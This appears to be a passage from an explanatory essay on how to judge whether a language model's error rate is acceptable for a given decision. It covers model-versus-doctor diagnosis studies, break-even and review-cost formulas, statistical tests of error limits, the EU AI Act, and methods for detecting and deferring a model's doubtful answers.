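At triage, that is 51 patients for o1 and 42 and 38 for the two doctors. By admission, o1 was only two patients ahead of the better doctor. The grading was also uncertain, since the two graders gave the same score to only 54% of the answers. In a separate set of teaching cases, an early version of o1 included a median of 92% of the dangerous conditions that a doctor must not overlook in its lists of possible diagnoses, but this was not significantly better than the doctors. A model can therefore be right more often overall without being clearly better at avoiding the most harmful errors.

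Microsoft has since reported a much larger gap for its system MAI-DxO, which coordinates a simulated panel of physicians. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* describes the test, in which a doctor or an AI starts with a short case summary and has to request each further finding from another model that holds the full record. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) reported that MAI-DxO got 83.2% of 304 published cases right and the doctors got 36.1%. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

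The published cases came from a New England Journal of Medicine series known for difficult cases. The doctors were generalists who could use textbooks and the internet, according to *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). In ordinary practice a generalist could refer such a patient to a specialist, so the doctors' 64% error rate on these cases is not the health system's error rate. Specialists may do better in their own field. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, Guo, Du and colleagues (2026) gave three language models and two physicians 125 questions from a Chinese qualifying examination in prenatal ultrasound. The chief physician scored highest, though the five scores did not differ significantly.

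*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* rejects such comparisons as scientifically invalid because doctors who see only text can't look at or listen to the patient. This is a good objection to any claim that the models could replace doctors, but it goes too far. A test on identical records does measure who draws better conclusions from them, and the Boston records came from a working hospital rather than a tidy teaching case. The researchers don't claim more than that. One of them, Adam Rodman, said in KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) that the model would probably have done less well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

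A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening offers a sounder comparison, although its AI was not a language model. The trial, whose full results Gommers and colleagues published in The Lancet in January 2026, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. The radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could have been due to chance.

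The comparison group in Sweden received the usual care, whereas the doctors in the diagnosis studies worked under test conditions. The researchers also counted actual cancers, including those found later, so the result did not depend on other doctors' opinions. Two radiologists working together missed about 26% of cancers, although some of the missed tumours may have grown after the scan. The group with AI still missed nearly one in five, but a hospital that refused the system for that reason would have missed more. The trial tested radiologists with AI help, so its results don't show how well the AI would do alone.

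### What "people err too" leaves out

The fact that people also err cannot be evidence for any particular model, because it is true whether the model is good or bad. It would support trusting GPT-3.5 as much as any model released since. Somebody has to measure the error rates of the model and of people on the same work, and sometimes the model will do worse. Lawyers who look up precedents in a legal database instead of asking a chatbot will overlook some rulings and misread others, but they are very unlikely to come back with a ruling that never existed.

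People also usually work under safeguards that prevent or catch their mistakes. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) lists some of the precautions that societies have developed. Casinos rotate their dealers because people make mistakes when they repeat a task for too long. Hospital staff write on the limb that needs surgery, and they count the instruments afterwards in case one is still inside the patient. Courts of appeal correct the errors of trial courts. The best answer to the point about surgeons and judges is that society tolerates their mistakes partly because other people have a good chance of catching them. The comparison should therefore use the human error rate that remains after these checks.

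A check that catches human errors may not catch a model's. In double-entry bookkeeping, the bookkeeper records every transaction twice, once as a debit and once as a credit, and the two totals have to match. If someone mistypes one entry, the totals will differ. But if a program invents an entire transaction and enters it on both sides, the books will still balance. A dishonest bookkeeper can do the same, which is one reason auditors ask for receipts, but the system relies on most bookkeepers being honest. Schneier and Sanders argue more generally that models make different kinds of errors than people do and need their own checks.

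Some existing checks catch a model's errors. In the New York case, the opposing lawyers found the false citations, as they might have found a human misquotation. Other checks are practical only with machines. Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combining the answers, which few human experts would tolerate. A fair test would therefore compare a person under the usual checks with a model under whatever checks suit it, but the medical studies mostly compare a doctor alone with a model alone.

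People can also be held accountable for their decisions. A court can order a negligent doctor to pay damages and a regulator can take away a lawyer's licence, but nobody can punish a language model in a way that would compensate a victim. Eastern Eye's *AI does better than doctors at diagnosing emergencies, finds new study* reported that experts commenting on the Boston results asked who would be responsible if an AI made a wrong diagnosis, and that there is no clear rulebook.

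The court cases show that someone can still be held responsible when a model errs. Judges fined the lawyers who had filed invented rulings, and Deloitte refunded part of its fee. Holding a person responsible is fair when they signed the work and could have checked it, but less fair when they had no realistic chance of finding the error.

The weight accountability deserves depends on why it matters. If it matters because the threat of punishment makes people careful, their error rate already reflects that benefit, so adding it to the comparison would count it twice. But accountability may also matter for its own sake, because victims deserve compensation and a defendant deserves a judge who can explain the sentence. A lower error rate provides neither, so a country could reasonably keep human judges even if a model made slightly fewer mistakes.

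Dawes heard a related objection to formulas from a young woman at a fair, who complained that it was horribly unfair for a psychology department to reject her on numbers alone, without an interview. Dawes thought that an interview would not have shown the department what she was like either, and that choosing a less accurate method because numbers seem cold cheats applicants. This defence suits a simple formula better than a language model. With a formula, an applicant can see how much her grades counted and point out a mistake in the sum. A language model can give reasons, when asked, for rejecting her, but Schneier and Sanders warn that it can also make up a plausible explanation for a mistake.

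## The case for setting a tolerance for each decision

On the third view, whether an error rate is acceptable depends on the decision, because errors do far more harm in some decisions than in others. Most people would happily use a model that put one holiday photograph in 20 in the wrong album, but a pharmacy would have to stop using a model that got one dose in 20 wrong.

The mathematician John D. Cook gives a simple version of this view in *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost* (2025). He says anyone considering AI for a task should ask how serious an error would be and how much work it would take to check the output. A bad generated image rarely harms anyone, and people can judge it at a glance. Computer-generated speech takes more work to check because somebody has to listen to all of it. Code varies on both measures. An experienced programmer can fairly easily fix code that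 he or she could have written, but Cook advises against letting a non-programmer generate code for a safety-critical system. He recommends avoiding AI for tasks where errors are serious and checking takes a lot of work, unless somebody can first make the errors less serious or the checking easier.

Cook's questions omit the alternative and give no figure for how many errors are too many. A few prices are enough to calculate such a figure.

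### The break-even rule

Suppose an organisation has many similar cases to decide and could use either a person or a model. Every error costs it *L*, whoever makes it. The person gets a share *a* of the cases wrong and the model a share *e*, but the model saves an amount *S* on each case. Using the model adds (*e* − *a*)*L* to the average cost of errors and takes *S* off the cost of deciding. The model is therefore the better choice when

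*e* < *a* + *S*/*L*

The right-hand side is the error tolerance, the highest error rate at which the model is still worth using. For example, suppose a person costs $20 a case and is wrong 4% of the time, while a model costs $1 a case and is wrong 5% of the time. The model saves $19 a case.

| Loss per error | Error tolerance | Average cost per case, person | Average cost per case, model |
|---|---|---|---|
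| $50 | 42% | $22 | $3.50 |
| $500 | 7.8% | $40 | $26 |
| $5,000 | 4.38% | $220 | $251 |
| $50,000 | 4.04% | $2,020 | $2,501 |

With the same error rate, the model is a good choice in the first two rows and a bad one in the last two. It breaks even when an error costs $1,900, because its one extra error in every 100 cases then cancels out what it saves on those cases.

The table also shows that comparing error rates is good enough when errors are very expensive, because the saving then hardly matters and the model has to be about as accurate as the person. When errors are cheap, a model that errs much more often can still be the better choice. The tolerance in this example never falls below 4%, however large the loss, because the person's errors cost as much as the model's.

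At a loss of $15 per error, the formula gives a tolerance of more than 100%, so even a model that was always wrong would be better than the person. This is correct, but only because nobody should pay a person $20 to avoid a loss of $15, and the organisation would do better to leave the cases alone. The model should always be compared with the best available alternative, which may be to do nothing. If that alternative is a formula that costs less to run than the model, *S* is negative and the model has to make fewer errors than that formula.

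Errors on the same task can also differ in how much harm they do. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang et al., 2026) gave each of 15,000 questions a weight for the harm a wrong answer would do. To set the weights, language models compared the questions in groups of four and picked the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm, and the researchers checked a selection of the results against human judgments. Half of the questions had no proper answer, and a model earned credit for declining those. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.5 Plus and MiMo V2.5 each got about 61% of the answerable questions right, but they scored 0.82, 0.76 and 0.75 out of a possible 1. The differences in score come partly from how often the models declined the unanswerable questions, not only from how harmful their errors were. Still, an organisation for which some errors do far more harm than others should multiply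 the rate of each kind of error by the loss it causes and add up the results.

### Putting a price on an error

*L* is usually the hardest number to find. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) defines the price of an error as the most that the organisation using the model would pay to avoid one. It suggests more than $100 for a hospital's medical notes and perhaps $1 for a search on a shopping site. The paper also found that this price determines which model to buy. On hard mathematics problems, models that reason before answering were worth their higher fees once an error cost more than one cent. If each minute of waiting cost $10, an error had to cost about $10 before these models were worthwhile.

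For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson work out a price from malpractice lawsuits. They take the average payout as $500,000 and assume that two-thirds of lawsuits follow a genuine error. A doctor faces a claim about once in 13.5 years, or once in roughly 100,000 diagnoses, and they assume that one diagnosis in 100 is wrong. The chance that an error leads to a lawsuit is then (2/3 × 1/100,000) ÷ 1/100, or one in 1,500, and a 1,500th of $500,000 is $333. (They also give the price as "about $1,000", which their own figures don't support.)

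This is a reasonable estimate of what an error costs a doctor or an insurer, but a poor estimate of the harm to patients. The calculation leaves out the harm to the other 1,499 patients who were misdiagnosed and did not sue. An organisation that counts only its own losses will therefore set its tolerance too high whenever other people bear most of the harm.

A rough estimate of the cost of an error is often enough. In the example above, the organisation only needs to know whether an error costs more or less than $1,900. Zellinger and Thomson recommend repeating the calculation for a range of prices, because the best choice often stays the same over much of the range. Someone who wants to use the model may also choose a price that lets it pass. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends fixing all such weights and limits before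 anyone looks at the test results.

### When checking the output pays

Cook's second question, about the cost of validation, leads to a similar formula. Suppose a person reviews every output at a cost of *r* per case. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of the model's errors (the catch rate) and replaces a share *f* of its correct outputs with wrong ones (false overrides). Review is worth its cost when

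*r* < (*e* × *d* − (1 − *e*) × *f*) × *L*

The model with a 5% error rate makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and each error loses $500. A reviewer who catches half of them corrects 25 but, by wrongly overriding 1% of the 950 correct outputs, introduces 9.5 new errors. The review therefore removes a net 15.5 errors, which saves $7,750, so it is worth paying up to $7.75 a case. If the reviewer catches only 20% of the errors, the review removes a net half an error per 1,000 cases and is worth just $0.25 a case. If the catch rate is below 19%, the review adds more errors than it removes.

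The same reviewer can do more harm than good if the model improves. If the model's error rate fell to 1%, a reviewer with a 50% catch rate would correct five errors in 1,000 cases and introduce about ten. The benchmark *HALLMARK* (2026) shows the same problem in software that uses language models to check citations. When few citations are bad, most alarms are false, so the software is worth using only where bad citations are common or a person will review the alarms.

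Review can also make an unacceptable model acceptable. At a loss of $50,000 per error, the model on its own was worse than the person. Suppose a reviewer costs $5 a case, catches half the errors and wrongly overrides 1% of the correct outputs. The final error rate is then 3.45%, and the average cost per case falls from $2,501 to $1,731, below the person's $2,020. A fair comparison would also include the option of having someone review the person's work.

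Factories have used a simpler version of this rule for decades. In 1986 the statistician W. Edwards Deming advised manufacturers to inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeded the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one, and otherwise to inspect none. This is the formula above for an inspector who makes no mistakes. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, finds no fault with the logic but warns that the cost of accepting a defective part is hard to assess, because most of it is damage to the company's reputation. Lonkar proves a version for reviewers who make mistakes, in which an item should be reviewed when the chance that it is correct is below 1 − *h* − *r*/*L*, where *h* is the error rate that remains after review. This version gives the same answer as the formula with catch rates and false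 overrides.

Deming's advice is all or nothing because the inspector can't tell which parts are more likely to be defective. If a system can flag its doubtful outputs, reviewers can concentrate on those. But the riskiest cases aren't always the best ones to review, as *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) points out. Suppose one kind of case has a 10% chance of error and reviewers catch a fifth of the errors, while another has a 5% chance and they catch three-fifths. Reviewing 100 cases of the first kind corrects two errors, and reviewing 100 of the second corrects three.

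### Acting on a probability

When the output is a probability, the user has to decide how high it must be before acting. Meteorologists' standard method is to compare the cost of protection, *C*, with the loss it prevents, *L*. Someone who protects pays *C* for certain, and someone who doesn't can expect to lose *pL*, where *p* is the probability of the event. Palmer and Richardson explain in *Decisions, decisions…!* (2014) that the user should therefore protect when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*, the cost-loss ratio.

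Suppose protection costs $1,000 and an unprotected loss would be $10,000, so the ratio of cost to loss is 0.1. Acting on a 12% forecast is correct, even though the event won't happen 88% of the time. Over 100 such forecasts, protecting every time costs $100,000, while never protecting costs about $120,000. A manager who looked only at the 88 times protection wasn't needed would wrongly conclude that the forecasts were useless.

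Kucharski's crisis analyst can use the same rule. A flag from the model means about a 9% chance of a real crisis, so the analyst should raise the alarm if it costs less than 9% of the loss it would prevent. If a false alarm would be very expensive, the analyst should read the reports first.

The right threshold depends on the user, so a forecast that gives only a yes or a no will suit some users and fail others. Palmer and Richardson compared two kinds of rain forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts for the summer of 2014: a single detailed forecast, and an ensemble, which runs a weather model many times and takes the share of runs with rain as the probability. For users with very high or very low cost-loss ratios, the single forecast was no better than knowing how often it usually rains. The ensemble was more valuable at every ratio and useful to a much wider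 range of people. For the same reason, somebody who asks a language model whether a supplier will go bankrupt should ask for a probability.

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. If the event occurs only 6% of the time when the forecast is 12%, protecting 100 times costs $100,000 but prevents losses of only about $60,000. The rule also requires that protection prevent the whole loss. If protection prevents only half, the user should divide the cost by half of *L*, which doubles the threshold.

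### Showing that a model meets the limit

An organisation that has worked out its tolerance still has to show that the model's error rate is below it. Even a perfect test score only puts an upper limit on that rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. About 300 cases without an error are enough to show that the rate is below 1%. Lonkar calculates that showing it is below 0.1% takes 2,995 error-free cases.

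Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make these side effects look more common than they are. The rule gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower.

A good model can easily fail a test that allows no errors. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without an error. A larger test can allow some errors; with one error, for example, it takes about 470 cases to show that the rate is below 1%. The organisation should choose the size of the test in advance, because a tester who keeps adding cases until the model passes will pass too many bad models.

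Tests also need to be much larger when the model's error rate is close to the tolerance. At a loss of $50,000 per error, the tolerance in the earlier example was 4.04%. A test would need about 2,000 cases to have an 80% chance of showing that a model with a true error rate of 3% meets it.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the ones the model will handle. Lonkar warns against treating invoices that follow one supplier's template as independent. A model that can read that template may get all 300 right and still fail on the next supplier's. Someone also has to know the correct answers. In the example, the person who normally decides the cases is wrong 4% of the time, so that person's decisions are not accurate enough to show an error rate below 1%.

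Finding the correct answers can be the main expense of testing a model. At $20 a case, 300 cases cost $6,000. If each error costs $500 and the model saves an average of $14 a case, the test pays for itself after about 430 cases. For a decision that comes up ten times a year, that would take more than 40 years. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that it is sometimes cheaper to have a language model grade most of the outputs while people check enough of the grades to measure its mistakes. It also shows that if the grader's accuracy is too uncertain, this never saves money, however expensive human checking is.

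A test result applies only to the version tested. Papadakis, a specialist in factory inspection, notes that Deming's rule assumes the production process is continuously monitored and that no parts come from a period when the process was out of control. Language model suppliers often replace their models, and a newer model can be worse for a particular user. In Lei and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol got 75% of the answerable questions right, compared with 61% for the older GPT-5. But it declined only 62% of the questions that had no proper answer, compared with 80% for GPT-5, and its overall score was slightly lower. An office that often receives questions based on false premises could get worse results after such an upgrade.

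Retesting after an update is cheaper than the first test because the organisation already has the correct answers. It can rerun the same 300 cases for $300, at $1 a case. It will need new cases if anyone has used the old ones to adjust the system or if the work has changed.

### Where average loss is not enough

All of these rules minimise the average loss, which makes sense for somebody who faces many similar decisions and can absorb some losses. The forecasting company ClimateAi gives the example of a sorghum grower who can harvest early to avoid a frost or wait for the crop to grow. At a 5% chance of frost it may be worth waiting, and the company says a grower who follows the odds will most likely profit over many years. But a grower who would go bankrupt after losing one crop might not stay in business long enough to make that profit.

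Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, shows how much this can change the best decision. In his example, a hazard strikes on one day in 30 on average and the cost-loss ratio is 0.1. To minimise the average loss over a month, the forecaster should issue warnings on about 8% of the days without the hazard, but the figure rises to 23% if the aim is to limit the loss in an unusually bad month.

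Stephenson's formulas give an average monthly loss of about 0.81*L* with the first policy and 0.99*L* with the second, compared with *L* with no warnings. The second policy is more cautious, and it gives up nearly all of the average saving in return for protection against bad months. A large company could reasonably choose the first policy and a small one the second, even if they had the same forecasts and costs.

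A related problem is that some harm is irreversible. If a model wrongly rejects an expense claim, the employee can appeal and be paid later, so the error does little harm beyond the delay, but an unnecessary amputation is permanent. A larger *L* can represent some of this difference, but if one error could destroy the organisation or kill many people, there may be no later decisions over which to average the losses.

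Average loss also does not show who bears it. Suppose an employer uses the model with a 5% error rate to screen 10,000 job applicants in place of the person with a 4% error rate, and each error costs the applicant $500. The employer saves $190,000, while 100 more applicants get a wrong decision, at a total cost to them of $50,000. The break-even rule favours the model because the saving exceeds the harm, even though the employer keeps the saving and the applicants bear the harm. The employer could in principle compensate these applicants and still come out ahead, but most of them would never find out that they had been wronged.

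*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) includes recruitment among the areas where automated decisions directly affect people's rights and opportunities. A supporter of the break-even rule could put a higher price on violating those rights, and the model would fail the rule at more than $1,900 per error. That would address the complaint that the harm was undervalued, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks an applicant is entitled to a fair decision whatever the employer would save, because a large enough saving would still outweigh a violation at any finite price.

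Finally, an average error rate can hide errors that fall mostly on a small group. If a minority makes up a tenth of applicants, a model that is wrong for 41% of them and 1% of everyone else has an overall error rate of 5%, the same as a model that is wrong for 5% of each group. The break-even rule treats the two models as equal, but few people would think the first was fair. To detect the difference, the employer has to measure the error rate separately for each group, with enough cases from each.

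### Fixed limits, margins and the law

One response to these problems is to set limits that no saving can justify exceeding. Aviation regulators, for example, expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers instead use backup systems and calculate how likely several parts are to fail together. That calculation is hard for a language model because nobody knows the failure rates of its parts. Where a limit is that strict, it is more realistic to put a simple safeguard around the model, such as a program that blocks any prescription above the maximum dose.

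Lonkar proposes less extreme limits for software that reads financial documents. A system that copies long descriptions perfectly may be very accurate on average and still drop minus signs or read 1,250.00 as 12,500.00. Lonkar therefore gives each critical item, such as amounts, signs and account numbers, its own maximum error rate, and the system must meet every limit however good its average is. Showing that a system meets several limits takes more evidence, because each test has its own chance of passing a bad system. With ten limits of 1% each, keeping the overall confidence at 95% would take about 530 error-free cases per item instead of 300.

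A fixed limit can also exclude a model that errs less often than the person it would replace. Such limits make most sense when the task can be left undone, as when an airline grounds an aircraft. A hospital has to keep diagnosing patients even if nobody meets the limit.

Medical researchers often use a relative standard instead. In a non-inferiority trial, they try to show that a new treatment is not worse than the existing one by more than a margin they chose beforehand. They may accept a slightly less effective drug if it is cheaper or easier to take. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a painkiller study that used both approaches. If none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the rule of three would put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected a few liver problems whether or not the drug caused them, so they also planned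 to compare these patients with others who had not taken it, using a non-inferiority limit of 1.05 times the other patients' rate.

The break-even rule gives such a margin, *S*/*L*. In the earlier example, the model could be up to 3.8 percentage points worse than the person when an error cost $500, but only 0.04 points worse when it cost $50,000. The organisation should measure each new model against the original alternative. If it allows each model to be one point worse than the last, five updates could add five points to the error rate without any single update exceeding the margin.

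The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Their instructions must state how accurate they are and by what measure, but the Act sets no required number or margin. The European Commission's *Recital 74* page adds that the right level depends on the system's intended purpose and on the generally acknowledged state of the art. This fits the view that tolerances should differ between decisions. But a state-of-the-art system may not be better than the alternative. For example, the best recruitment software available could still be less accurate than the recruiters it replaces.

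Article 15 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in certain sensitive areas, which the National Law Review says include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

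Until the standards arrive, providers have to decide for themselves what "appropriate" means. Punzi and colleagues worked with a bank on a hypothetical recruitment system. They point out that a company that builds such a system on someone else's language model is responsible for meeting the Act's requirements, but may be unable to get the technical information it needs to show that it has.

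## Whether a model's errors can be recognised before anyone acts on them

An organisation that knew which of a model's answers were doubtful could send those to a person and use the rest, even if the model's overall error rate was too high. The case against error-prone output depends on users being unable to tell which answers are wrong without repeating the work. In January 2025 Schneier and Sanders gave a reason to believe that they can't. They argued that people's errors tend to come at the edge of what they know. Somebody who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. People also make more errors when they are tired or distracted, so colleagues can guess when to double-check.

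Schneier and Sanders saw no pattern in which topics language models get wrong. A model might be as likely to make a mistake in calculus as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it would sound equally confident either way. Someone using a model for a business problem would therefore have to check its answers for basic errors, such as about what money is, as well as for errors about what makes a product profitable.

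They qualified this by noting that small changes in wording can change people's answers to opinion polls as well as models' answers. Models tend to guess familiar place names, much as people go with whatever comes to mind first, and some models lose track in the middle of long documents, as people perhaps do. People also occasionally make random, incomprehensible mistakes, though society tends to keep those who do so often away from important decisions.

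### Whether the errors are scattered

Later research has found more of a pattern in models' errors than Schneier and Sanders did. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that models' mistakes in mathematical solutions formed tighter groups than people's. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that models made broadly the same kinds of mistake as people on a set of reasoning puzzles. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), three simple filters caught 52% of the errors that a small model, Qwen-7B, made when writing a specialised kind of computer code. One filter, which only looked for three operations that don't exist, matched 35% of the errors by itself.

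These patterns help a developer who has collected thousands of a model's errors, but a new user could hardly guess that the model keeps inventing the same three operations. A user needs a pattern by topic, and the claim that errors are scattered holds up better across topics. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy ranged only from 71% in procedural and administrative law to 81% in labour law, so a user who asked only about labour law would still have got a wrong answer about one time in five.

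### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest way to look for doubtful answers is to ask the model for a probability that it is right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 models with 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some questions could be answered only by someone who had been present, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing every answer with 25% confidence would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and the more confident Opus was, the more often it was right. Five of the models did worse than guessing, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

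A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105, about the same as the best models. The score also rewards getting more answers right, and the volunteer got 70.5% right compared with Gemini 3.1 Pro's 82.7%. If each had given their overall accuracy as their confidence on every question, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. Varying confidence from question to question halved the volunteer's score but cut Gemini's by only 28%. This fits the view that people have a better sense of what they don't know, although one volunteer is little evidence about people in general. The result also shows that the best models are not equally confident about everything.

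Some small models are highly confident even when they are wrong. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested the on-device model that Apple makes available to developers, which is tiny by current standards, with about three billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It assigned its answers to factual questions an average confidence of 98.8%, although most of the answers were wrong.

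The researchers then asked whether a user could spot the errors in other ways. They took 3,019 confident answers and trained a classifier on 15 features that anyone could see, such as length, readability, hedging words and stated confidence. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the classifier would rank the right one higher about 55% of the time (an AUROC of about 0.55), compared with 50% by chance. None of the features measured whether the answer made sense, so a reader who knew the subject might have done better.

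Asking the same question several times worked much better. Pandey and colleagues had the model answer five times and discarded the answer if the attempts disagreed too much. On 103 factual questions, this raised accuracy from 43% to 83% on the questions the model still answered, but it answered only 28% of the questions. On questions with a false premise, such as one about something that doesn't exist, confident inventions fell from 75% to under 3%. Of the signals that took little compute, only the length of the answer helped, and only on mathematics problems, not on factual questions.

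### Signals inside the model and in the rest of the answer

The probabilities that a language model computes for each token can show uncertainty that its text doesn't express. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that these probabilities predicted errors by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They were also a far better predictor of when it would decline to answer than the difficulty of the question was. But suppliers of commercial models often don't let customers see these probabilities.

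A model's probabilities also need to be checked against how often it is right. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, gave several models routine business decisions, such as whether to pay an invoice. Gemma-4-31B, a mid-sized open model, gave its chosen option a token probability of at least 99.9% in 78% of the decisions, though it was right only 74% of the time. With another open model, Qwen3.6-27B, token probabilities could be used to select 42% of the decisions while keeping the error rate among them to 5% or less. The probabilities that the model stated in its replies could be used to select only 4% at that error rate.

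A wrong answer sometimes contains a warning, but not where readers look for it. In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested 12 recent models on engineering problems, some of which involved impossible designs, such as a steel beam under more load than it could carry. Each reply had to include a status of "solved" or "cannot solve". Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs and none of the 70 possible ones. In the main test, the slightly older Claude Opus 5 solved all 20 problems with possible beams but rejected only one of the 20 impossible beams.

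In that test, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash together gave answers for 74 impossible designs. In 27 of those replies, all from the two Opus models, the text showed that the load or speed was over the limit, but the status was still "solved". An engineer reading the whole reply could have caught the error, but a program that read only the status would have passed it on. When Yang and Wang asked only whether a new set of designs was feasible, Opus 5 and Gemini rejected every impossible design and accepted every feasible one. Users can therefore sometimes expose an error by asking about the doubtful point separately.

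### When to pass a case on

Once a usable signal of doubt exists, someone must decide how much doubt should make the model abstain. The standard answer is Chow's rule, from 1970. If an error has probability *p* and causes a loss *L*, using the answer causes an average loss of *pL*. If deferring the case to someone else causes a loss *D*, the model should abstain when *p* is greater than *D*/*L*. The cost-loss ratio for weather forecasts rests on the same reasoning, with protection against the weather in place of deferral.

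In the earlier example, a model costs $1 a case and is wrong 5% of the time, and a person costs $20 a case and is wrong 4% of the time. If an error costs $500, sending a case to the person costs an average of $40, which is $20 for the person's work and $20 for their errors. The model should therefore hand over any case where its chance of error is more than 8%.

Suppose the office sorts 1,000 cases by the model's confidence. The model makes 5 errors in the 500 cases where it is most confident (1%), 9 in the next 300 (3%), 6 in the next 100 (6%) and 30 in the last 100 (30%). Coverage is the share of cases the model answers itself, and risk is the error rate among those. A risk-coverage curve plots one against the other, and the table gives four points on it. The costs include the model's fee for all 1,000 cases and the cost of having a person decide the cases the model doesn't answer.

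| Coverage | Risk | Average cost per case, $500 per error | Average cost per case, $50,000 per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | $23.50 | $1,261 |
| 80% | 1.75% | $16 | $1,105 |
| 90% | 2.2% | $15 | $1,203 |
| 100% | 5% | $26 | $2,501 |

If each error costs $500, the cheapest option is to pass only the last 100 cases to the person. The model's overall error rate of 5% is below the 8% limit, but the limit applies to each case, and the model would get 30% of those 100 wrong. If each error costs $50,000, the limit falls to about 4%, so the office should pass on the last 200. At that price, the model alone costs more than the person alone, who costs $2,020 a case, but dividing the work between them costs little more than half as much as using the person alone. The example assumes that the person errs on 4% of cases in every group, so the saving would be smaller if the person also found the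 model's doubtful cases hard.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) combines coverage and risk in a single score. If an answer is worth giving only when its chance of being right is at least *t*, the score is coverage × (1 − risk − *t*), and a system that never answers scores zero. With *t* at 96%, the example model scores −0.01 if it answers everything and 0.018 if it answers 80% of cases. An organisation could use this score to compare a model that answers fewer cases with one that answers more.

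This only helps if the model's confidence is related to its errors. If it isn't, the curve is flat, and an office that keeps only the most confident half of the answers has the same error rate as before. Real curves usually slope, but by very different amounts. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested open models as content moderators. Keeping the most confident half of Qwen2.5-32B's decisions cut the error rate from 13.6% to 4.4%. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it fell only from 46% to 33%, which is still far too high for most purposes.

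*HALLMARK* gives an example of a flat curve. A conventional program for checking citations, which abstains when its databases have no matching record, wrongly flagged about 5% of good citations whether or not the count included the ones it couldn't verify. Abstaining did help it find more of the bad ones. Language models on the same task could reduce their false alarms by abstaining when unsure, but how often they abstained depended on the instructions. Rewording them raised the share of cases that one Claude Sonnet model marked as uncertain from 2% to 8.7%. An office should therefore measure the curve with the exact instructions it plans to use.

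### Promising a maximum error rate

A threshold that worked on past cases may have worked partly by luck. To promise a maximum error rate, an organisation has to test its threshold statistically on cases with known answers, just as it would test a model against its tolerance. Rafe and Das measured how much this reduces coverage when they required 90% confidence that no more than 5% of the accepted decisions would be wrong. Most of their tests involved decision models, which read a text and a list of options and return a probability for each option instead of writing a reply.

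With that requirement, a commercial decision model called Jev could decide 53% of cases in a test of sorting requests to a virtual assistant into 150 categories, but only 8% in the test of business decisions. No model could decide more than 16% of the business cases. Many could not meet the requirement there however few cases they decided, so a person would have had to decide every case.

The guarantee accounts for much of the lost coverage. On the assistant requests, a threshold chosen on separate data without a guarantee let Jev decide 93% of cases, and 4.9% of those decisions were wrong. With the guarantee, under 1% were wrong, so the test turned out to be much more cautious than necessary. More cases with known answers would allow a less cautious threshold. The 8% figure may also make Jev look worse than it is. The "correct" answers to the business decisions came from another language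 model, which gave the same answer as before only about 74% of the time, so some of the decisions counted as Jev's errors may have been reasonable.

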